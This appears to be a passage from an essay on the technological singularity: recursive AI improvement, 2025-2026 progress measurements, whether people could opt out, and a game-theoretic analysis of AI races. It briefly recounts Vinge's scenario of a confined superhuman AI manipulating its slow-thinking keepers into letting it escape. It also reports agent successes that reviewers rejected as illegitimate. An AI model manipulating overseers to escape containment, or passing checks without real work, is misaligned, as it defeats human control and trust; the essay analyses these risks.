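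The simulated singularity within six years is therefore best understood as a date by which the model must have stopped describing reality. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes capability will literally become infinite. Such a model can still be useful if it describes growth well for long enough before it breaks down.

### What an infinite score would mean

A measure of capability can also go to infinity because of the scale chosen. Ord considers a machine measured by how long it runs, on average, before making a mistake. If the machine becomes perfectly reliable, that time goes to infinity, while the percentage of tasks it gets right only rises to 100. The machine might still be unable to learn a new skill or do anything the test did not include.

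Whether growth counts as exponential depends even more on the scale, as with the chess ratings. Singular growth remains singular on a logarithmic scale, because when a number rises without limit, so does its logarithm. Converting to a scale with a maximum, such as a percentage, removes the singularity. A forecaster would have to show that the quantity affects more than one narrow set of tasks before treating infinity as a sign of a transition in human affairs.

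Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that AI might become extremely good at improving AI software, where computers can easily check the results, without improving nearly as fast at other useful work. Even if software research did run away, the effects on the economy might then be much smaller.

### Why measurements can't settle the matter

A loop can also accelerate for a while and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which occur when AI can improve only part of a process. Suppose training a model involves two procedures that each use half the computing power, and AI can speed up only one of them. Progress may accelerate at first, but even if that procedure eventually needs no computing power, training will still need half as much as before. Some software also has little room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most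 twice as fast.

A loop that is too weak today could likewise become strong enough once AI learns to do the tasks that limit it. In both cases *p* changes, so an estimate that is accurate now could be wrong later.

Even perfect measurements would not solve this problem. Two AI projects could both have a *p* of 2 until capability reaches 1,000, after which *p* stays at 2 in the first but drops to 0.5 in the second. Every measurement before that point would be identical, but only the first project would reach infinity, in year 10. Predicting when capability will reach 100 requires knowing only how the loop behaves up to that level, whereas predicting a singularity requires knowing how it behaves at every level.

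Real measurements are also rough, and the best estimates of *r* are close to 1, where a small error changes the prediction completely. Ord accepts that a *p* above 1 over some range is evidence for an explosion and a *p* below 1 is evidence against it. He suggests also tracking whether *p* is rising and how far generation times can fall, and says governments could require leading AI companies to report those times. But he warns that unless researchers assume the form of the equation in advance, measurements over a finite stretch can neither confirm that an explosion is under way nor rule one out.

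## What measurements of AI progress show in 2025 and 2026

Data from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI progress has sped up, at least at some companies, and that AI is part of the reason. However, a feedback loop well below the critical point for runaway progress could have produced the same figures. Measurements can show whether AI has been improving faster and how much of the research it now does, but no finite number of them can prove that progress will run away.

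### How long a task AI can finish

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the times of the successful attempts to estimate how long each task takes a person. Each AI agent, a system that uses tools to work through many steps, then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time, and the agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the agent usually finishes several times faster.

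In January 2026, METR (2026) calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 197 days since the record began in 2019 (about 3.6-fold growth a year), but about every 131 days since 2023 (about sevenfold a year). In October, METR's data still gave nearly the same recent doubling time, 129 days (95 percent interval 104 to 158), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

Growth in the horizon has therefore sped up since 2019, but METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. This is weak evidence against runaway growth, because nearly all those models came out before AI could do much AI research. The data can't show whether automating AI research has changed the pattern of growth since then.

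METR's chart may not show this either. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that the latest models fail. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, was already at about 12 hours, and several later models have no published horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added in a November update that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

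A passing score can also overstate what an agent achieved. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. In a separate study listed in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of several software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests.

### How a time horizon could become infinite

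Toby Ord's warning about infinite scores applies to time horizons. Suppose an agent has a fixed chance, in each hour's worth of a task, of making a mistake that makes it fail the task. If the chance is 10 percent, its time horizon is about 6.6 hours. At 1 percent the horizon is 69 hours, and at 0.1 percent it is 693 hours. Over the same range, the agent's success rate on one-hour tasks rises only from 90 to 99.9 percent.

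If the chance of a mistake starts at 10 percent and falls by one percentage point a year, reliability improves steadily, but the horizon grows roughly hyperbolically and becomes infinite in year 10. An agent that still made mistakes but always noticed and repaired them could also have an infinite horizon.

An agent with an infinite time horizon would be an important achievement, but it would not necessarily have infinite general ability. It could complete a well-specified software task of any length, yet it might still be poor at choosing a research question or running a laboratory, since METR's tasks test neither. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

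### OpenAI's loss curve

Researchers can also measure what a language model learns in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives figures for how well the company's models predict a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that they had not seen in training.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 25 percent gives 1.39, and 50 percent gives 0.69. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over the whole sample. A lower loss means better prediction.

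*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight segments to loss data going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 17 percent a year after it. Other fits give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

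The break is large, but AI doing research is only one possible cause. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then used the accumulated ideas and computing power all at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. The earlier figures fit this account. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The ratio of seven is so high partly because the old trend was nearly flat.

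Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. Some critics worry that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models split text into pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so changing their length can change the loss even if the model has learned nothing new.

A deeper problem is that loss and ability do not move together. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki, that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. That stage produced much of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when the loss barely moved. In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, but Techkoll reports that the trends in the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's index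 of ability did not change at the same time. METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning, which affects test scores but not loss.

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve too. METR thought it also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. So the evidence is good that pretraining improved faster at OpenAI in 2026, but much weaker that this sped up progress across the whole field.

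### Whether Anthropic's pace has doubled

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also examined internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of this acceleration. It saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further.

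The strongest published evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but outsiders can check little of it. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which includes models the company has not released.

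*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) found that the same chart also fits quite well with a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On this reading, progress still accelerated somewhat, but part of the apparent doubling came from one unusually good family of models.

A pseudonymous writer on AI, nostalgebraist, raised a more serious challenge in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch index had also roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited that speed-up to AI agents, which were still too weak to help much. Anthropic's speed-up came in late 2025 and might be the same effect of reasoning training, arriving later. In that case, each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, and then continued along a steeper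 straight line.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of this account. Progress accelerated on three of its four measures of ability around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a kind of work that recent training has not focused on.

METR's explanation and nostalgebraist's lead to different predictions. If reasoning training caused the doubling, Anthropic's new pace should hold steady. If AI's contribution to the research caused it, the pace should rise again as better models do more of it. A year of data is too little to tell which explanation is right, although METR saw evidence that its critics did not.

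### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. The median researcher made only modest use of coding agents in January, but by August was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

These numbers measure how much OpenAI uses AI, which can rise much faster than what it achieves. OpenAI itself warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with them. As AI takes over the easy tasks, those that are hard to automate take up more of the researchers' time. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

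OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, comes closer to measuring useful work. In October, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

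Doubling a success rate in seven months is rapid progress, but an agent that completes each task with a probability of 46 percent will finish a project of five consecutive tasks unaided only about 2 percent of the time. People therefore remain essential even when agents do almost half the individual tasks. OpenAI called humans "still central to AI development", according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

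In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If Claude had done that 26 percent instantly and nothing else had changed, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because Claude's share still takes time.

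Counts of code are even harder to convert into speed. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), the METR researcher Thomas Kwa argued that individual researchers had therefore probably become more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagreed. The gain depends on how heavily research relies on code. If research output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, for example, eight times as much code only doubles output.

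Decrypt reported in October 2026, however, that Google DeepMind had measured the pace of progress more directly and found no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

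In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. Both statements could be true if AI's help only offset the growing difficulty of research, keeping progress steady instead of letting it slow. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer results in mind. In either case, AI can help build its successor without making each generation arrive faster than the last.

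### Why the share of automated work cannot settle it

A simple model shows why a laboratory can automate much of its research without passing the critical point. Suppose the laboratory's staff and chips stay the same, and people make one improvement in every round of development. Each improvement makes AI better at research, leading to an average of *k* more improvements in the next round. The table shows the total number of improvements per round.

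| Round | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.9 | *k* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 8.8 | 57.3 |

A laboratory moving twice as fast as its people could alone might be in any of these columns. It could have settled permanently at that pace with a *k* of 0.5, be in the second round with a *k* of 0.9 and on the way to a tenfold speed-up, or be in the second round of a runaway. AI would account for about half of the improvements in all three cases, so the share of automated work would not distinguish them.

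With a *k* of 0.9, AI would eventually make 90 percent of the improvements, but if people stopped contributing, each round would produce 10 percent fewer improvements than the last until progress died out.

The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic is a large effect, and a company that expected to end up in the first column could easily end up in the third. But the doubling alone isn't enough to determine which column Anthropic is in.

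### What Altman and Clark were declaring

None of these figures directly contradicts the people who said in 2026 that the singularity had begun, because they were not claiming that the loop had passed its critical point. Altman had already written in 2025 that humanity was past the "event horizon", and in July 2026 he spoke of one exponential with no decisive tipping point. This is close to what Kurzweil means by "singularity", a period of very rapid change along a smooth curve.

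In that sense, Altman could be right even if AI research still depended on people. But if there is no tipping point, the growth curve cannot show why the singularity began in 2026 and not in 2023 or 2029, so the reason has to come from what AI could do by then. OpenAI also still has an important change planned, since it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Clark based his October announcement on AI's ability to work at the frontier of science. This is closer to Vinge's sense, although he required a mind that surpasses people, and AI can make original discoveries in some fields without surpassing people overall. The mathematics that AI produced in 2026 strongly supports Clark's premise, but it does not show that the feedback loop is self-sustaining, because a new theorem does not necessarily help anyone build a better AI. Anthropic estimated that, two months before the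 announcement, people were still leading about three-quarters of its research.

### How to recognise a self-sustaining loop

The shape of the curve alone cannot show whether AI progress is sustaining itself. A self-sustaining loop can produce exponential growth if every round takes the same time, but ability could also grow exponentially simply because spending does. AI companies have been buying more chips and spending more on research every year. OpenAI, for example, noted that its researchers were running more experiments in 2026 but also had much more computing power.

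The clearest test would resemble Fermi's gradual withdrawal of the control rod in Chicago. An AI company could hold its staff and computing power constant and measure the pace of progress after it put each new model to work on research. The loop would still be below its critical point if progress sped up and then settled at a new pace, and above it if progress kept speeding up for many rounds. Two or three rounds would not be enough to tell, because a *k* of 0.9 looks much like a *k* of 1.1 at first, as the table shows.

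No leading company is likely to freeze its computing power for an experiment, but researchers can look for weaker signs. If the loop were accelerating by itself, ability would grow at a rising rate while staff and computing power grew no faster than before. Speed-ups would also recur, so progress at Anthropic would go from twice its old pace to three or four times, instead of following a new straight line as OpenAI's did after 2024. Generation times would shorten without reducing how much each generation improved. The acceleration would also appear at several companies and on several measures, unlike the 2026 break in OpenAI's loss, which did not appear in the indices of ability.

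A company could also withdraw AI from some randomly chosen projects and measure how much they slowed down. Repeating this with each new model would show whether AI's contribution was growing, if the company stopped resources from moving between projects. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August 2026, the number of chips devoted to Astra fell by 59 percent in a week in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. Work on other models expanded to use about 85 percent of the freed computing power, so total use hardly changed.

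## Whether individuals and communities could stay out

Even if AI research became self-sustaining inside a few companies, nobody outside them would have to use the results. But people who refused might not be able to go on living as they wished.

### People who remain unenhanced

Kurzweil expects most people to merge with machines, through microscopic robots in the capillaries of the brain, but he doesn't think everyone will have to. In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (Vinge and Kurzweil, 2002), he called those who declined MOSHs, short for "Mostly Original Substrate Humans". He predicted that superintelligent machines would use a trivial part of their capacity to meet all the MOSHs' needs and would honour them as ancestors. In a 2001 piece for the website Edge, he said that people who stayed biological "really won't notice" the singularity, except that machines would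 seem to be their "transcendent servants".

Some of Kurzweil's other statements are less reassuring. *Merging Human and Machine* (Kurzweil, 2000) gives a timeline that ends with people without implants unable to take a meaningful part in conversations with those who have them. In the 2002 chat, he said that people would have to merge with the technology to avoid being crushed by the singularity. The timeline is compatible with his statement about servants, since unenhanced people could be comfortable and still have no say in anything important. But his warning about being crushed is hard to reconcile with the idea that people could fail to notice the change.

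The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford gave a different reason for thinking that most people could stay out. Hanson (1998), *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, collected comments on Vinge's idea from 13 of the 34 people invited, including Benford. Benford predicted that most of humanity would not take part, and that if a small group went beyond everyone else's understanding, the rest would "barely be aware". He thought the group would suffer breakdowns and power failures like anyone else and would still need other people to get anything physical done.

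In a mailing-list discussion of Benford's comment, the physicist Michael Nielsen replied that a superintelligence might find ways around such obstacles. He added that even if it didn't, the breakdowns might be temporary, and the rest of humanity could then follow the first group. Vinge objected only to the claim of dependence, because he thought the superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and would not particularly need the "stay-behinds".

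This objection matters because the people who stay behind have something to bargain with as long as the departing group needs food, electricity and factory workers from them. If Vinge is right, they lose that bargaining power, whether or not they notice the departure.

### How the Amish choose

In the 2002 chat, host Gardner Dozois mentioned the Amish as people who had trouble keeping up even with the twentieth century. Kurzweil answered that they "seem to fit in well". The Amish, a Christian group of more than 400,000 people, nearly all in the United States, don't reject all technology. Each congregation of a few dozen families has its own largely unwritten rules, called the *Ordnung*, which members reaffirm twice a year.

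Many congregations forbid members to own cars but let them hire a driver. They keep telephones out of the house but allow one in a shed at the end of the lane. They refuse electricity from the public grid, yet run workshop tools on compressed air and charge batteries from solar panels. In each case, they consider how the device would affect the community. A family with a car can easily live and work far from its congregation, and a telephone in the kitchen can replace visits.

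A community can make refusing a technology practical in ways that a person alone cannot. Someone who gives up driving in an ordinary suburb may live miles from work and friends. Amish families live within a buggy ride of one another, worship in one another's homes and run their own schools, so they can manage without driving.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari expects *Homo sapiens* to die out within about a century because people will find the new powers of engineered beings too attractive to resist, according to ACM Ubiquity's *An Evolutionary Singularity*. On this view, people could remain free to stay human until nobody wanted to. The Amish are some evidence against him, since more than four in five of their children choose baptism as young adults and their population doubles about every twenty years. But the Amish have mostly turned down conveniences and entertainment, and they go to modern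 hospitals when they are ill, so their example is little evidence of whether people would turn down a treatment that doubled their lifespan.

A community that refuses a technology can also deny its members the choice to use it. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), the two men agreed that local resistance would not stop technological progress. Kurzweil pointed out that some people still plough with oxen, and that this has not noticeably slowed the chip maker Intel. More, a transhumanist philosopher, worried about the people such resistance leaves behind, such as a woman who dies in childbirth because her culture denies her medical care.

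### How refusal becomes impractical

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried that people would become dependent on machines without deciding to. His 2000 *Wired* essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, discusses a passage he found in one of Kurzweil's books. The passage describes people handing over more and more decisions because machines make better ones. Eventually, society becomes too complicated for people to run, and they can't switch the machines off because doing so would amount to suicide.

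Joy had finished the passage before he learned that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. He condemned the murders but thought the reasoning had some merit, and he later urged people to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake. Each person who hands over a decision may get a better result, and the harm comes only from all these choices combined. But the argument assumes that nobody keeps the ability to manage without the machines. A community that had never adopted them would have kept its old skills, and in the chat Vinge suggested that ordinary humans might have a place as "a safety reservoir in case of tech disasters". They could do this only if they didn't depend on the machines indirectly. A village without computers would still be in trouble if computers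 ran the factories that made its medicines.

The history of the car shows how individuals can lose the option too. Kaczynski used this example, but the social critic Ivan Illich had already argued in the 1970s that cars could gain a "radical monopoly" over travel. When few people had cars, those who preferred to walk lost very little. As more people drove, employers and shops moved to places that drivers could reach easily, and roads became dangerous to walk along. In many places people could no longer get to work without a car, even though no law required them to buy one.

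The option to live without a technology can disappear suddenly even if adoption is steady. Suppose a village of 1,000 people has one shop, which needs 400 customers to stay open. Every year, 50 villagers buy cars and start driving to a supermarket instead. For twelve years, the people who walk to the shop notice little difference. In the thirteenth year, the number of customers falls to 350 and the shop closes. Each driver chose freely, but together they removed an option that 350 people were still using.

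In his reply to Hanson's contributors, Vinge predicted that new infrastructure technologies would be so much better and so easy to install that "adoption will be forced", even on places that had invested heavily in older ones. He also imagined a kind of "third world" scattered through rich countries, perhaps city block by city block.

Still, the car did not have this effect everywhere. More than half of households in New York City have no car, compared with about one in twelve nationwide, because New Yorkers can walk or take the subway. People can keep it practical to refuse a technology if they are willing to pay for the alternative. With AI, this might mean requiring banks to keep human staff or letting patients ask for a doctor who works without software. The villagers could also have saved their shop if 400 of them had agreed to keep using it, and the Amish make roughly this kind of agreement.

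### Living on others' sufferance

Vinge thought comparisons with the Amish missed the main difficulty. In the chat, he said the gap between superhuman minds and people would be like the gap between humans and animals, or perhaps between humans and something more primitive still, rather than the gap between an industrial society and a pre-industrial one.

In his 1993 essay, Vinge asked readers to "think of the different ways we relate to animals". We keep some as pets, protect some in reserves and eat others. Many lose their habitat to people who never think about them. An animal can stay out of human civilisation in the sense that it doesn't use our technology, but its survival depends largely on our decisions.

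Kurzweil replies that looking after unenhanced people would take almost none of the machines' resources. But unenhanced people would also occupy land and use energy that more powerful beings might want for something else. People could easily afford to feed every wild orangutan, yet orangutans have lost much of their forest because farmers can grow oil palms on the land.

Vinge could imagine humans and superhuman minds living in peace. Superhuman minds might prefer to live elsewhere, such as on the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster. Hans Moravec had suggested that old-style humans might keep the Earth while fierce competition went on elsewhere. Vinge worried that some "second and third rate superhumans" might be stuck here with us.

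An important weakness of the comparison with animals is that people will design at least the first intelligent machines and can try to make them care about human beings, whereas rabbits did not design humans. When Dozois asked why such superior minds would bother to serve anyone, Vinge quoted Yudkowsky's answer that "they were designed originally to like us". If the design worked, the people who stayed behind could be quite safe, though they would still depend on the goodwill of others.

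Good proposed a moral rule for this situation, which Vinge paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge thought the idea was wonderful but found it hard to say what a superior being would gain by following it.

### What makes a choice free

These arguments conflict partly because a person can be free to refuse something in a weak or a strong sense. The philosopher Joseph Raz usefully explained the difference in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), arguing that people control their own lives only if they have the necessary mental abilities, are free from coercion and manipulation, and have an adequate range of options.

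Raz illustrated the last condition with two examples. A man has fallen into a pit and cannot get out. He has enough food, but he can only decide things like when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her, so she can never think about anything except how to survive. Both make choices all day, but Raz held that neither has an autonomous life, because the man's options are all trivial and the woman's decisions must all be about staying alive.

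A worker who must accept a brain implant or become destitute is in a position like the woman's. The law may allow the worker to refuse, but the alternative is too terrible for the choice to be free. Kurzweil's unenhanced humans are at more risk of ending up like the man in the pit, with everything provided and nothing important left to decide. They need not be as badly off as he is, since they could still raise families, practise a religion or write music for one another. Whether this would be enough depends on how much they could shape their own communities.

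Raz's condition does not guarantee any particular option. Nobody can make a living as a medieval knight now, but people still have plenty of other worthwhile lives to choose from, so they are no less free. Similarly, people who would have liked a world without AI would not lose their autonomy merely because that world had gone, but they would if every life still open to them was trivial or desperate.

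Applying this to people who stay out means asking whether anyone forbids them to refuse, whether they can live a decent life if they do, and who would protect that life if someone more powerful wanted to end it.

### What the Amish depend on

The Amish had to go to court for some of their permission to opt out. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court considered the case of three fathers whom Wisconsin had fined $5 each for keeping their children out of high school. The children, aged 14 and 15, had finished eighth grade, but state law required them to attend school until they were 16. The Court ruled that the law violated the families' freedom of religion.

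The ruling would do little to protect someone who rejected AI for secular reasons. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a way of life based on purely secular considerations did not qualify for this protection, and gave the example of Henry David Thoreau, who withdrew to Walden Pond because of his personal philosophy. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that the Court had considered the parents' wishes but largely ignored the children's. A child who leaves school at 14 may find it hard to choose a life outside the community, so a group's freedom to stay out can reduce its children's access to the range of options that Raz thought each person needed.

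The Amish also have a workable life, though they have had to adjust it to outsiders' demands. In the late 1960s, milk buyers in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, insisted that farmers cool their milk in large refrigerated tanks. Amish leaders accepted the tanks, and farmers powered them with diesel engines and batteries instead of connecting to the grid. As land became more expensive, many Amish men left farming for workshops and building trades, where they often sell to outsiders. Their way of life survives partly because outsiders still buy what they make.

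The Amish depend almost entirely on others for protection. They refuse to serve in the armed forces and generally avoid defending themselves in court. A committee led by a Lutheran minister organised the legal defence in *Yoder*. The state makes exceptions for them, but within limits. In 1965, Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security, the public pension scheme. But in *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court refused to extend the exemption to an Amish employer, partly because the tax system could not work if every religious group could opt out. Congress later changed the law to exempt Amish employers and their Amish workers.

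These exceptions place little burden on the majority, since fewer than one American in 800 is Amish. The Amish are also peaceful, and the Constitution protects religion. Their success is good evidence that a community can stay out when a more powerful society is willing to let it. Vinge doubted that superhuman minds would be as willing, and the Amish example does not address that doubt.

### Declining a technology and escaping its effects

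The Amish choose not to own cars, but some still die when cars hit their buggies. Similarly, a bank can use AI to reject a loan application from someone who refuses to use AI. The kind of threshold society crosses determines whether people lose only the ability to escape a technology's effects or also the ability to decline it.

In the village with one shop, the threshold was how many people had switched to cars. Once too many had, the rest could no longer manage without one, so in practice they could not opt out. A community can sometimes prevent this by keeping enough of its members from switching.

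When machines cross a threshold in what they can do, people can usually still refuse to use them, but refusing can leave them poorer. English handloom weavers in the early nineteenth century could keep working at home after power looms arrived, but their earnings fell by more than half, partly because factories made cloth more cheaply. If AI could do nearly all paid work for less than a person needs to live on, people could still refuse to use it, but few could earn enough to support themselves. Those with land might grow their own food, as long as they could keep the land.

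When a feedback loop reaches its critical point, people outside the loop are not directly affected. An AI company's research could become self-sustaining without changing anyone else's job or shopping that day. The effects would come later, when the results of the research reached some other threshold. People could also still be free to opt out after a point of no return, but only if they were given permission.

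When the threshold is a level of danger, staying out gives almost no protection. Kurzweil called an unstoppable engineered virus a grave threat in the chat. If AI made such a virus easy enough to build, a single user could release it, even if the technology had only a hundred users, and it would infect people who had never touched a computer. A community could avoid this risk only by persuading everyone else to give up the technology too, or at least to keep it out of dangerous hands.

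## Whether humanity could decline to cross the threshold

### Why Vinge expected bans to fail

The most ambitious way to opt out is to get everyone to give up a technology. Vinge thought this could not work. He wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," because a ban would only let competitors develop it first.

Vinge also expected milder precautions to fail. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler suggested that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them and examining their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves as prisoners of masters who think a million times more slowly. While half a minute passed for the masters, a prisoner would have about a year to think, and sooner or later would offer helpful advice that led to escape. Developers could instead build strict rules into the machine's mind, but Vinge thought this would make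 it less capable, so competitors would favour the more dangerous version without them.

Costly safety rules can survive competition when a government imposes them on every competitor. Drug companies, for example, spend years on clinical trials, even though any one of them could reach the market sooner by skipping them. Vinge's argument that competition would defeat a ban is therefore much stronger for rival countries, which have no government above them, than for companies within one country.

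Vinge thought humanity could influence how it crossed the threshold but not whether it did. He called people "the initiators" and compared the singularity to an avalanche, which a small push can start. They could choose the starting conditions to make a good result more likely, though he admitted that they might not know which way to push. He suggested putting more effort into amplifying human intelligence, for example by letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, so that the first superhuman mind might grow out of a human one.

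### A game between two rivals

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can test this argument. Suppose two rival countries must each decide whether to cross the threshold by building superhuman AI. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each outcome is worth to one of the countries.

| | Rival refrains | Rival crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Country refrains | 3 | 0 |
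| Country crosses | 4 | 1 |

Each country scores one point more by crossing than by refraining, whatever its rival does. Both therefore cross and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had refrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it explains how governments could fear the technology, as Vinge imagined, and still race to build it.

The table assumes, however, that crossing is safe for the country that does it. Let *q* be the chance that crossing leaves that country with nothing, perhaps because it loses control of its AI. Crossing alone is then worth 4(1 − *q*) on average. This is less than 3 if *q* is above 1/4, so a country that trusts its rival to refrain will refrain too. But a country that expects its rival to cross gets 0 by refraining and 1 − *q* on average by crossing, so it will cross unless *q* is 1. When *q* is between 1/4 and 1, mutual restraint and mutual crossing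 are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

If one side trusts its rival to refrain with probability *p*, refraining is worth 3*p* on average and crossing is worth (1 − *q*)(1 + 3*p*). Refraining is therefore better when *p* is greater than (1 − *q*)/(3*q*).

| Chance that crossing ends in disaster | How sure a country must be that its rival will refrain |
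|---|---|
| 20% | Even certainty is not enough |
| 30% | 78% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 11% |

These figures depend on each country's own estimate of the danger. A government that puts the danger at 10 percent will cross the threshold whatever its rival does. If the rival knows this, it will cross too, even if it puts the danger at 50 percent. Evidence of danger therefore helps only if both governments believe it.

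Making AI partly safe can also leave everyone worse off in this game. At a danger of 40 percent, two countries that trust each other refrain and get 3 each. If research lowers the danger to 20 percent, each does better by crossing, so both cross and get 0.8 each. A larger prize also makes restraint harder to sustain. If crossing alone were worth 30 instead of 4, restraint would be stable only if the danger were above 90 percent.

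Inspections can help even if crossing carries no danger. Suppose a country that breaks an agreement has a probability *d* of being found out early enough for its rival to cross too. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3*d* on average, which is less than 3 if *d* is above 1/3. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without catching every violation, as long as they are likely enough to catch one before it gives the cheat a decisive lead.

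In the game, the country left behind gets nothing even if its rival's attempt ends in disaster, which makes sense if the disaster would spread. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, pointed out in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023) that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compared the racers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person who runs may drown them all.

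Restraint is harder with more developers. If ten developers could each cross the threshold alone, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of refraining, the chance that all ten refrain is only about 60 percent.

### Joy's relinquishment and Kurzweil's reply

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), Bill Joy asked scientists to give up some research altogether. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, which governments can watch. Joy feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would one day need only knowledge, so that a small group could cause a catastrophe. The products of these technologies might also copy themselves, so a single accident could spread.

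Joy did not trust defences to keep up with such threats, and concluded that the only realistic choice was to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He wanted inspections like those proposed for biological weapons, but on a much larger scale, and he wanted scientists to swear an oath not to work on weapons of mass destruction.

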